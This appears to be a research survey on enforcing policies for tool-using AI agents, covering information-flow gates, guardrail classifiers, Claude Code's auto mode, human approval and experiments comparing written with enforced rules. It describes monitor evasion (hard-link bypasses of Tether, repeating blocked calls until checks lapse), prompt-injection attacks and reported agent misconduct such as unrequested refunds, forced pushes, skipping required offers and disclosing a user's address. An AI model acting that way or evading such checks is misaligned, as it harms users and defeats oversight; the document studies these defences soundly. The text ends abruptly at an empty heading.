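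### Following the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and passes them on whenever the data moves. *Tether* does this for agents that use a command line. On a scale that runs from public through internal and sensitive to secret, it keeps a label σ for each file and a label *T* for the agent's context. The main rules for updating them are:

- When the agent reads a file, *T* becomes the higher of *T* and the file's label.
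- When the agent writes to a file, the file's label becomes the higher of its old label and *T*.
- When a command copies a file without displaying it, the copy takes the original's label, or the destination folder's if that is higher, and *T* stays the same.

Suppose `servers.csv` is sensitive, `report.txt` is public, and the agent may upload only public data. The agent uploads `report.txt`, copies `servers.csv` over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because `report.txt` is now labeled "sensitive". Copying the data through several temporary files wouldn't help the agent, since the label follows each copy.

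Labels can also spread too far. Under these rules *T* never falls during a session, so an agent that reads one sensitive file can't upload anything to an ordinary website afterwards, even an unrelated file. The gate can't detect which parts of the context influenced the model's output, so it has to treat the output as influenced by all of them.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured how much this assumption matters. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the researchers used FORGE to enforce the policy of FIDES, an information-flow design that blocks consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the context. They compared it with their own provenance policy, which checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. In a third condition, a language model chose which tools to permit based on the user's request. All four conditions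 repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Control | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Tool list chosen by a model | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.2% |

The two gate policies stopped nearly all attacks, and the rest affected the agent's final written answer, which the gate didn't check. But the FIDES policy more than halved the ordinary tasks the agent completed, because most office work involves acting on something another person wrote, and the policy treats any context containing such text as contaminated. The provenance policy does better because it checks the specific action and its target.

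The test is probably unfair to FIDES as a complete system. Its designers built it into the agent's planning, where it can keep untrusted results out of the model's context. FORGE doesn't change how an agent plans. CaMeL, which the researchers discuss but didn't test, also restructures the agent, by separating the plan from the data it works on. Such designs may preserve more useful work, but a company can't easily add them to an agent it bought from someone else.

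### Limits in the operating system

Ordinary sandboxes apply a fixed list of files and network addresses. Tether combines a sandbox with labels, which creates a timing problem. It can't determine what a script will do until the script runs, and by then the script may already have caused damage.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records the requests the command makes to the operating system, while a local proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. Tether translates these requests into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the layer, and the held traffic never leaves the machine.

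The translation is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. A command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether marks the agent as having read secrets and blocks its later actions. In tests on recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration, such reads caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

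Those 74 came from 1,590 harmless runs, a rate of 4.7%. Tether blocked all 344 attacks. The researchers counted only runs in which they could trace and model every action. They also refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, so both figures may be better than a new user would get.

Tether also shows how hard it is to build a monitor that people can verify. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved seven guarantees about its 24 rules, including that secret data never enters the agent's context. The proofs assume that Tether has correctly identified what each command did, which is unproved and depends on the operating system, the tracing software and the proxy. When the researchers had another model attack early versions on ten tasks, it got past the monitor in 40% of them through faults the proofs didn't cover. One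 was that the tracer overlooked hard links, which give an existing file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the attacker no longer succeeded.

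## Guardrail models and human approval

When a rule depends on the meaning of ordinary language, developers have a guardrail model or a person decide. Both can block a call, but unlike a correctly specified gate, they can also misjudge one that the rule clearly covers.

### A decision gate, step by step

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a system that splits the work between code and a guardrail model. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the company's policy and writes three things for each tool that changes something: a list of yes-or-no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and a short program for anything that involves dates or sums. When an airline's customer-service agent proposes to cancel a booking, the check goes like this:

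1. The harness holds the call.
2. The program reads the call and the earlier tool results, and reports any violation that the records prove, such as a booking that is too old to cancel.
3. The guardrail model, Kev, reads the policy, the conversation, the tool results and the proposed call. It writes no text. For each question, such as whether the customer really asked to cancel, it returns the probability that the answer is yes.
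4. An answer counts as no only if that probability is 5% or less. JevAct flags the call if the program found a violation or if the answers fail the combined rule.
5. The harness discards a flagged call and asks the agent to try again. It adds the reasons to the context for that attempt only.

The agent gets two such revisions, and then its next proposal runs unchecked. This prevents a mistaken judge from blocking the agent forever, but a forbidden call also runs if the agent proposes it three times in a row.

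### What the threshold does

Kev objects only when its estimated probability of a yes is below 5%. If it estimates a 20% probability that the customer asked to cancel, the answer still counts as a yes, even though a no is four times as likely by that estimate.

In a replay of 260 airline calls, 101 of them wrong, Kev flagged 32 of the wrong calls and only 2 of the 159 correct ones, so it missed 68% of the errors. The threshold was only part of the reason. The compiled questions cover the company's policy but not everything the customer wanted. In 42 of the wrong calls, the agent broke none of the rules they check, so even a perfect judge using them could have caught only 59.

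A simple calculation shows what a threshold implies. Let *p* be the probability that a call is fine, *M* the harm of missing a violation and *F* the harm of a needless block. Blocking is the better choice if

(1 − *p*) × *M* > *p* × *F*

which means *p* < *M*/(*M* + *F*). A threshold of 5% is therefore right only if a needless block is 19 times as harmful as a missed violation. That seems backwards for a system in which a needless block costs one extra attempt. But the formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, and the researchers don't claim that Kev's are. JevAct also asks many questions about each call, and every question is another chance of a false alarm.

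A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. On the shorter inputs, a smaller version of Kev caught 8 of 69 wrong calls at a 5% threshold and 16 at 10%, with no false alarms at either threshold. Its developer had validated it only on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. On longer inputs, it caught only 2 of 32 wrong calls.

### Verdicts and second chances

JevAct's effect on task success depends on the tasks. On the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight agent models, by 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this gain may be unrelated to forbidden actions, because on these tasks JevAct also checks whether an agent is giving up before it has tried every troubleshooting step, which is how agents usually fail there. The gain disappeared when a different model simulated the customer. On airline tasks, four models improved and two got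 worse.

A check also gives the agent a second chance, which could help even if the verdict is wrong. To isolate this effect, the researchers sent every change back to the agent once without judging it. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on airline tasks, this barely helped, while the full system raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 26% to 40%. With gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back or flagging calls at random worked as well as the full system. An improvement in task success therefore doesn't show that a guardrail model judges well.

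### Checking before the agent acts

JevAct runs only when the agent proposes a change or gives up. Some procedures go wrong earlier, in a step that involves no tool call, for example when the agent tells a customer to reset a phone before finding out what is wrong with it.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a guardrail model that runs before the agent answers each customer message. A model first turns the policy into a graph of steps. During the conversation, the guardrail model reads the policy, the graph, the conversation and a record of each request's progress. It follows the graph to the first step the agent hasn't completed, and the harness gives the agent that step as guidance. Facts such as eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them, whatever the customer claims.

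If the agent proposes a change too early, the harness removes the call and runs the guardrail model again. This block then switches off until the customer's next message, so if the agent ignores the guidance and repeats the call, the call goes through. If the guardrail model crashes, the conversation continues without it.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier system by the same researchers, also reads the full conversation, but it checks the conversation against a list for each tool and acts only when the agent proposes a change. The table compares the two systems, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and guardrail model. The first three columns show the share of tasks solved in all four runs. The last column shows the share of attempts on airline tasks in which a manipulative customer got a forbidden change.

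| Guardrail model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% | 12.5% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 8.7% |

PolicyGuide's large advantage is in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if it runs before every point where the agent could first depart from it. This extends the requirement of complete mediation to include what the agent tells the customer.

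PolicyGuide's other advantages over PolicyGuard are small. The airline and retail differences could be chance, and the attack results differ by only about three successful attacks out of 80 attempts per system. PolicyGuide did slightly better on airline tasks that required a refusal (100% against 91.7%).

When the researchers put the same graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the guardrail model, the agent solved 35.0% of retail tasks, compared with 57.5% without the graph.

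PolicyGuide also makes mistakes. In an audit of 18 failed runs, 10 failed because the guardrail model sent the customer to a human colleague too soon. PolicyGuide adds 34 to 56 cents to the cost of each conversation, and conversations take more than five times as long with it.

### Claude Code's classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is harder because there is usually no company policy to check the action against. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. First, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the same model assesses it again, this time with written reasoning.

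Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more dangerous calls through. If 100 out of 100,000 calls were dangerous, the full system would stop 83 of them and block about 400 harmless calls, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. The quick filter alone would stop 93 dangerous calls and block about 8,500 harmless ones, which most users wouldn't tolerate.

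The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who had said "clean up the PR" hadn't agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the shared history.

Auto mode is stricter than JevAct or PolicyGuide when an agent keeps trying after a denial. A denied call never runs just because the agent repeats it, and after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the harness stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the process.

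Auto mode's classifier does not check edits to files inside the project. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios found that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions, many of them made through such edits.

### When agent and checker make the same mistake

A guardrail model's miss rate on a test set can be a poor guide to its miss rate in use. Suppose it misses 10% of ordinary violations, but 80% of those caused by a misleading text that both the agent and the guardrail model read. If a quarter of the violations an agent attempts are of the second kind, the guardrail model misses 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%, or 27.5%, of all attempted violations.

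Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call this a circular dependency, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate its judge in the same way. Besides planted instructions, an ambiguous policy or the agent's own account of why an action is fine can mislead both models. Shared errors are probably more likely when the same model fills both roles, as in PolicyGuide, than when the judge is a separate model, as in JevAct.

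Anthropic withholds potentially misleading text from its classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results or the agent's justifications. If text planted in a tool result leads the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier sees only an unexplained upload that the user never requested. Showing the classifier the withheld text made it worse at catching overreach.

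But the classifier then can't check anything that depends on the text hidden from it. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that ID came from a search or the agent invented it. A customer-service checker has to read tool results, because it needs the booking record to know whether a refund is allowed. It is therefore exposed to anything someone has planted in those results.

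Delegation is another way for an agent and its classifier to make the same mistake. The main agent's instruction looks like a message from the user to a helper agent, so a classifier watching only the helper would treat the work as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the task.

A checker's benefit is easiest to measure with an agent that often fails without one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 planted attacks ten times each. OpenAI's automatic reviewer in Codex cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows very little about how well auto mode's classifier works.

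### How people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests; it had earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 1% of requests were bad, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99%.

In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

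Developers may well be more careful with their own code than the testers were, because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the classifier probably did better on them than it would on ambiguous cases, which are harder to classify. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

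The totals also show that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. But if the study used only a few different commands, one or two of them could account for this pattern.

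Many users have taken their own steps to reduce permission requests. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approve any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic's own measures to reduce requests include a sandbox, in which commands can run without a request, and auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Auto mode ignores the user's broadest approval rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

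In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the modes may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable because only the user knows what they meant, and a better model can't supply information missing from the request. They also note that none of the 21 commercial agent systems they reviewed in April 2026 relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That evidence is weaker now that auto mode does roughly this by default for many users. The argument about missing information still holds, but a person who approves an action without reading it doesn't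 supply that information either.

Human approval may work better if agents ask less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about design rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

### "Allow Always"

An approval can also work as configured and still surprise the person who gave it. In September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account without Robb's knowledge.

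SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Robb chose "Allow Always" when Muse requested permission, either once or permanently, to send automatic messages to buyers. The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He had expected another request before Muse accepted an offer. Meta said it found no breach of his privacy settings and, according to Mint, promised to make the permission request clearer.

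The permission covered a type of action, sending messages, while Robb was thinking about consequences. A message can answer a question about the keyboard, close a sale or reveal an address. Enforcing the same setting better would not have helped. Robb would have needed separate permissions for accepting an offer and for sharing his address, or a permission request that explained what "always" included.

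Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare* reports that Muse also proposed a price $100 below Robb's minimum and that Meta acknowledged this as an error. A gate that compared the proposed price with the minimum could have prevented it.

Permissions like Robb's tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" choices steadily widen what an agent may do, and that only two of the systems they reviewed offered any way to narrow it again.

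### Who writes the rules

In a review published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues also examined how commercial agents enforce written policies. They covered 14 policy layers, which are separate places where someone can write rules, such as CLAUDE.md or an administrator's settings. Five of the 14 rely only on the model to obey the rules. That count is approximate, because the review gives only four examples, and two of them (Devin's planning instructions and the instructions built into agents' skills) are missing from its list of the 14 layers.

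The review concludes that who writes a policy predicts how software enforces it. Ordinary users write rules in plain language, which only the model interprets, while developers and administrators write configuration files or code, which a program can apply exactly. Users therefore tend to get the weakest enforcement, and none of the 13 academic proposals in the review is designed for users who write rules in plain language.

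The review's own data suggest that a rule's form matters more than who writes it. Users write four of the commercial layers. Two, CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rules files, contain sentences and depend on the model to follow them. The other two, Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot CLI, have a fixed format, and software enforces them.

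## The same rule as text and as an enforced control

A company can often either write a rule as text or enforce it with a technical control. For example, "Offer a credit before any refund" can be a sentence in a policy document or a check that blocks the refund tool until the agent has recorded the offer. A handful of experiments change only the form of the rule. Agents usually violate the rule far less often when it is enforced, and in most of these experiments they finish about as many tasks as they do with the text version, or more.

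### What a fair comparison needs

The runs with the written rule and the runs with the enforced control need the same model, tasks and policy text, and the text is the easiest of these to get wrong. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on episodes designed to provoke a forbidden call. The model made one in more than 98% of episodes when it hadn't seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. A guardrail model trained for the job lowered the rate to about 8%. That is about nine in ten violations prevented if the baseline is the agent without the policy, but only about four in ten if the baseline agent has it.

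Researchers also need to count attempts, executions and completed tasks separately. A control that blocked every call would prevent every violation, but the agent would complete no tasks. An execution rate of zero could mean that the control stopped fifty attempts or that the agent never tried.

Two other problems are easier to miss. If the control's own checks also decide what counts as a violation, the control is almost certain to score better than the text rule. A denial also gives the agent a hint and another try, which may help even when the denial is wrong, as it did for one model in the JevAct study.

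### A refund policy with and without a guard

The most direct comparison comes from Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They work for Skilder, which sells the interface they tested. In their scenario, a customer on an expensive plan has had an outage and wants a refund. The company's policy sets out these steps:

1. Check what the customer is entitled to.
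2. Open a ticket.
3. Offer a 30-day extension, once.
4. If the customer declines, offer a 50% service credit, once.
5. If the customer declines that too, refund at most $500.

Every agent had instructions to fetch this policy with the same tool. The researchers compared three interfaces. With the flat list, the agent sees all the company's tools from the start. With specialists, a coordinating agent hands the work to another agent that has only the tools for its area. With Skilder, the agent picks a role, such as first-line support, and receives the tools for that role.

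They then added a guard to the flat list and to Skilder, but not to the specialists. The guard blocks the refund tool until the log contains a ticket, an extension offer and a credit offer. Six models, ranging from the small Ministral 3 14B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, ran each set-up five times, so all figures in the table are out of 30 trials.

| Interface | Guard | Premature refund | Guard blocked a refund | Recovered after a block | Completed correctly |
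|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | No | 9 | n/a | n/a | 20 |
| Specialists | No | 18 | n/a | n/a | 9 |
| Skilder | No | 5 | n/a | n/a | 25 |
| Flat list | Yes | 0 | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Skilder | Yes | 0 | 12 | 8 | 24 |

The agents almost certainly had the policy when they broke it. They retrieved it in 179 of 180 trials of two shorter versions of the conversation, which used the same policy and interfaces.

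Many of the 9, 18 and 5 premature refunds were probably made at the right moment, with a step missing from the log. The scoring program counted a refund as premature if any of the three earlier tool calls was missing. In one of the shorter versions, agents mainly failed by describing the extension to the customer without calling the tool that records the offer. In the other, where the customer turned down the extension and demanded a refund, agents paid before the customer had declined the credit in only 1 of 30 trials with the flat list, 4 with specialists and none with Skilder. Skipping a step still breaches procedure, but it costs the company less than refunding customers who would have accepted a credit.

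The guard has a matching weakness. It checks that the agent recorded both offers, but Stettler and colleagues don't describe any check that the customer declined them. An agent that recorded both offers and paid out straight away would apparently pass.

With the flat list, the guard raised the number of correctly completed trials from 20 to 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 and Qwen 3.5 from 2 to 4, while the other four models' scores did not change. With Skilder's own interface, the total barely changed because drops by Ministral (from 5 to 2) and Gemma (from 5 to 4) offset gains by Haiku and Qwen.

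Thirty trials are too few to tell which guarded interface is better. With Skilder, agents attempted a premature refund in 5 trials without the guard and 12 with it, although the guard shouldn't affect an agent before the first denial. That difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.08), and so could the difference between 27 and 24 completed trials.

The researchers' commercial interest is less of a worry than usual because they report that a plain gateway did slightly better than their product. But the layer that enforced the rules was a simulation with invented customer data. The zeros therefore apply to the design, and a customer's real installation could have faults that the simulation lacks.

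### When the text-only agent doesn't have the rule

Some of the study's other scenarios show larger differences but are weaker evidence. In one, a user demands a $1,200 refund from a support agent whose role allows at most $500. With the flat list, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. With Skilder, which enforces the limit, no refund above $500 went through.

The flat-list agent had only a generic system prompt and any hints in the tool descriptions, so the comparison is mostly between an enforced rule and no clear rule. The support specialist in the same scenario is a better text-only comparison, because its system prompt contained its role's policy but it had no enforced limit. When the coordinator could use only this specialist, no trial ended in a refund above $500 either. The enforced limit blocked only one attempt in 60 trials, so the trials barely tested it.

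The correct response was to refund nothing and pass the request to someone with more authority. With Skilder, agents issued an unrequested $500 refund in nine trials, seven with Qwen and two with Ministral. Each refund was within the limit but broke the policy because the customer hadn't agreed to a smaller amount. The specialists did the same in six trials. A ceiling on the amount can't prevent this, so Stettler and colleagues suggest adding a rule that requires a record of the customer's acceptance or a manager's approval.

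Another scenario separates the effects of text and enforcement a little better. A user claims that a manager has approved deleting some accounts. Agents with the flat list and the generic prompt carried out a destructive call in 23 of 60 trials. Agents with specialists, whose prompts contained their roles' policies, did so in 3. There were no destructive calls when the researchers removed the administrator role, either from the list of specialists or from Skilder's catalogue. Most of the improvement came with the specialists, but they changed the interface as well as the text.

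Written policy can also fail because a model dismisses it as prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.7 did this with the Skilder role's instructions in three of ten trials of an ordinary refund task. In one of those trials, it told the customer that the required offers weren't fair and that it had skipped them. The instructions had arrived as a tool result, and models learn to be suspicious of commands in tool results.

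### Repository rules as checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compared rules files used as text with the same rules enforced by software. GPT-5.2, running in the OpenCode harness, tried to fix 300 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues in 12 Python projects. In the first condition, it had only an AGENTS.md file in its context. In the second, it had the file, and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed GPT-5.2's code against it and sent back comments. In the third, it had the file, and software ran checks generated from it.

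Those checks work in two ways. For commands, a small script takes the place of a program such as `npm`, compares the command with the rules, and either refuses it or passes it to the real program. For code, other checks read what the agent has written and report each violation with its location. The agent then gets up to five rounds to correct the code. Only the command checks block violations, so the agent can still finish with code that breaks the rules.

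| Condition | Final patches with no violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rules file and a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rules file and checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

All the violations that survived the checks were about code, which is what one would expect if only the commands face a real gate.

The 21-point gain over the rules file alone is probably an overestimate. The checks that gave the agent feedback for up to five rounds also scored the final work in every condition, so an agent that received the feedback should score higher. The checks also make mistakes, since human annotators agreed with only 83% of a sample of the violations flagged in existing code. A language model wrote the rules files from each project's documentation and settings, so they may be easier to turn into checks than files that developers write.

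The reviewing model's 50.3% needs even more caution. Sharma reports it as the share of that group's patches that passed the checks. But the reviewing model's own assessment of the same patches gives identical results, with 151 of 300 clean and an average of 1.01 violations per patch. Two such different methods are unlikely to match exactly, so one set of figures may be a copying error. It is safer not to conclude from this result that a reviewing model makes compliance worse.

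The number of bugs fixed is the more trustworthy result, because the benchmark's own tests measured it. The checks clearly didn't stop the agent from doing its job, but it's less certain that they helped. The agent with the checks fixed 13 more bugs than the agent with only the rules file (p = 0.031), but Sharma didn't adjust for making three such comparisons. Extra rounds alone probably don't explain the gain, because the agent with the reviewing model had just as many rounds and fixed no more bugs than the agent without feedback.

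### Gates that raised task success

There is stronger evidence that enforcement can make an agent better at its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, in which the agent has the policy in its prompt but the booking tools accept any well-formed request. If the agent requests a cancellation that the policy forbids, the tool carries it out and returns no error. With gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database wrong with nothing in the log to show it.

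The researchers added four gates. Each reads the database before the agent changes anything and refuses one kind of change:

- a cancellation that the fare, the timing, the insurance or a flight already taken rules out;
- a change of baggage that gets the free allowance wrong;
- a change in the number of passengers;
- a change to a record that the agent hasn't read.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
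|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The close repetition makes the gpt-4o-mini result unusually reliable for this field, though the model is old. The gain for gpt-5.2 is less certain, since its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has repeated the experiment.

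If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly in the tasks where they fired. With gpt-4o-mini, a gate fired at least once on 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, compared with 5.0 points on the other 24, where chance could explain the rise. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives back the total:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4 points

About 10 of the 12.4 points therefore come from tasks where a gate intervened. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

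The gates differed a lot in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired. The baggage gate was right only 2 of 42 times, so it mostly blocked changes the agent should have made. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, success fell only without the cancellation gate. With gpt-5.2, three tasks on which gates fired went worse than before.

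In one task, the user lies about the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the cancellation gate handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16. An instruction to check the booking record before accepting the customer's claim might also have helped, although the agent could have ignored it. Reddy and colleagues argue that a firmer prompt couldn't have helped, because the model already had the rule and was working from a false fact, but that seems too strong.

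None of the tests used a firmer prompt, so the gain is over the benchmark's ordinary wording of the policy. Part of the gain may also come from text, because a gate's refusal includes the reason and so reminds the agent of the rule when it applies. Researchers could separate the effects of blocking and reminding by comparing a gate that refuses without explanation with a reminder that blocks nothing.

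The gates had no such benefit where the tools already enforced the policy. In the retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation returns an error. Adding gates there lowered the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, partly because a bug in one gate blocked retries that the tool would have accepted.

### Words, attempts and effects

All these agents had tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* tested the same prompts on models with and without tools. The models worked for a simulated bank whose written rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. They had either no tools, tools in an environment that blocked forbidden transfers, or tools in an environment that let them through.

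Without tools, Llama 3.1 never recommended a forbidden transfer. With tools, it attempted or made one in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request, and in 63% of runs with the plainest requests. Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of answers without tools, although the abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in that condition. With tools, it attempted or made a forbidden transfer in 0% to 76% of runs. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful because it shows that asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for recording its tool calls.

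The study's best-known figures, 82% attempted and 41% carried out, may come from combining two environments in which Llama behaved the same way. Each model handled 50 requests of each kind in each environment, which makes 100 runs with tools. If Llama broke the rule in 41 of the 50 runs in each environment, and the violations took effect in only one of them, the combined rates would be 82% attempted and 41% carried out. The paper doesn't give separate counts for each environment, so this is conjecture, but it is another reason not to treat the gap as a measure of what blocking achieves.

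### A judge outside the gate

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) used one program to judge every defence by what happened in the test environment, so no control assessed its own success. The agents were two small Qwen2.5 models, and the rule was to ignore instructions planted by an attacker. Each defence faced 156 attacks per model.

A warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller model obeyed the attacker from 67% to 65%, and the larger model from 86% to 55%. With a gate that permitted calls based on the task, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, respectively, and the gate let through 1.3% and 7.7%. The gate worked much better than the warning, but its rates were above zero because the judge could identify harmful calls that met the gate's rules.

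Marking untrusted text and adding a detector model lowered obedience to 12% and 0%, which was better than the gate for the larger model. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could revise them might have found a way past the detector.

The quality of the gate mattered as much as having one. Of 33 working variants of an attack, 18 got past a naive gate, 6 got past a hardened gate, and 1 got past a gate that issued narrow permissions for each task.

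### The results side by side

The table combines these experiments with two from the earlier comparisons of prompt wording. Where a study tested several versions of the text, the figures are for the versions named. Brackets in the enforced column show how often the agent tried the action or the control was triggered.

| Rule and study | Model | Runs per condition | Violations with text only | Violations with enforcement | Task success, text only → enforced |
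|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before a refund, flat list (Stettler and colleagues) | Six models | 30 | 9 | 0 (fired in 8) | 20 → 27 |
| Steps before a refund, Skilder (Stettler and colleagues) | Six models | 30 | 5 | 0 (fired in 12) | 25 → 24 |
| Repository rules (Sharma) | GPT-5.2 | 300 | 33.0% | 11.7% | 53.0% → 57.3% |
| Airline policy (Reddy and colleagues) | gpt-4o-mini | 250 | Not counted | Not counted (fired in 83) | 29.6% → 42.0% |
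| Airline policy (Reddy and colleagues) | gpt-5.2 | 250 | Not counted | Not counted (fired in 43) | 61.2% → 71.6% |
| Transfer limit, arithmetic requests (tool-affordance study) | Llama 3.1 | 50 or 100 | 41% | 0 (tried in 82%) | n/a |
| Planted instructions, prompt warning (*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*) | Qwen2.5 1.5B; 7B | 156 each | 65%; 55% | 1.3%; 7.7% (tried in 64%; 84%) | n/a |
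| Protected settings (*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*) | gpt-5.6-luna | 72 | 10 with fields named; 19 with effects named | 0 (tried in 26) | Permitted changes made: 19 of 36 → 22 of 35 |
| Approval before restoring or isolating a machine (Barbieri and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.2 | 200 each | 87.0%; 47.0% | About 0 | No measurable loss, but the test could hardly have shown one |

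Averaging down the columns would be a mistake because the rows measure different outcomes, including recommendations that an analyst could reject, patches with a misplaced import, and money leaving an account. Several experiments also used situations chosen to tempt the agent, so the rates in the text column are higher than a company would see in normal use.

The task-success results in the table are better than one might expect from a control that only blocks actions, partly because of how these studies define success. In the refund and airline tasks, a run that breaks the policy counts as failed, so blocking a violation can give a failing run another chance but can't make a successful one fail. In the refund study, six runs with the flat list recovered after a block, and total successes rose by seven. Success can still fall when a gate blocks an action the policy allows, as the baggage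 gate did. Sharma's bug-fixing tests are the table's one exception to this definition of success, since a patch could pass them and still break the rules.

When a rule is precise enough for a gate to enforce, a guardrail model may offer no further advantage. *NOMOS* tested its gate and a verifier modelled on PolicyGuard in the same harness and found no significant difference in task success. Over 250 simulations, the verifier needed 347 model calls, one for each decision to change something, and the gate needed none.

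### Reading a zero

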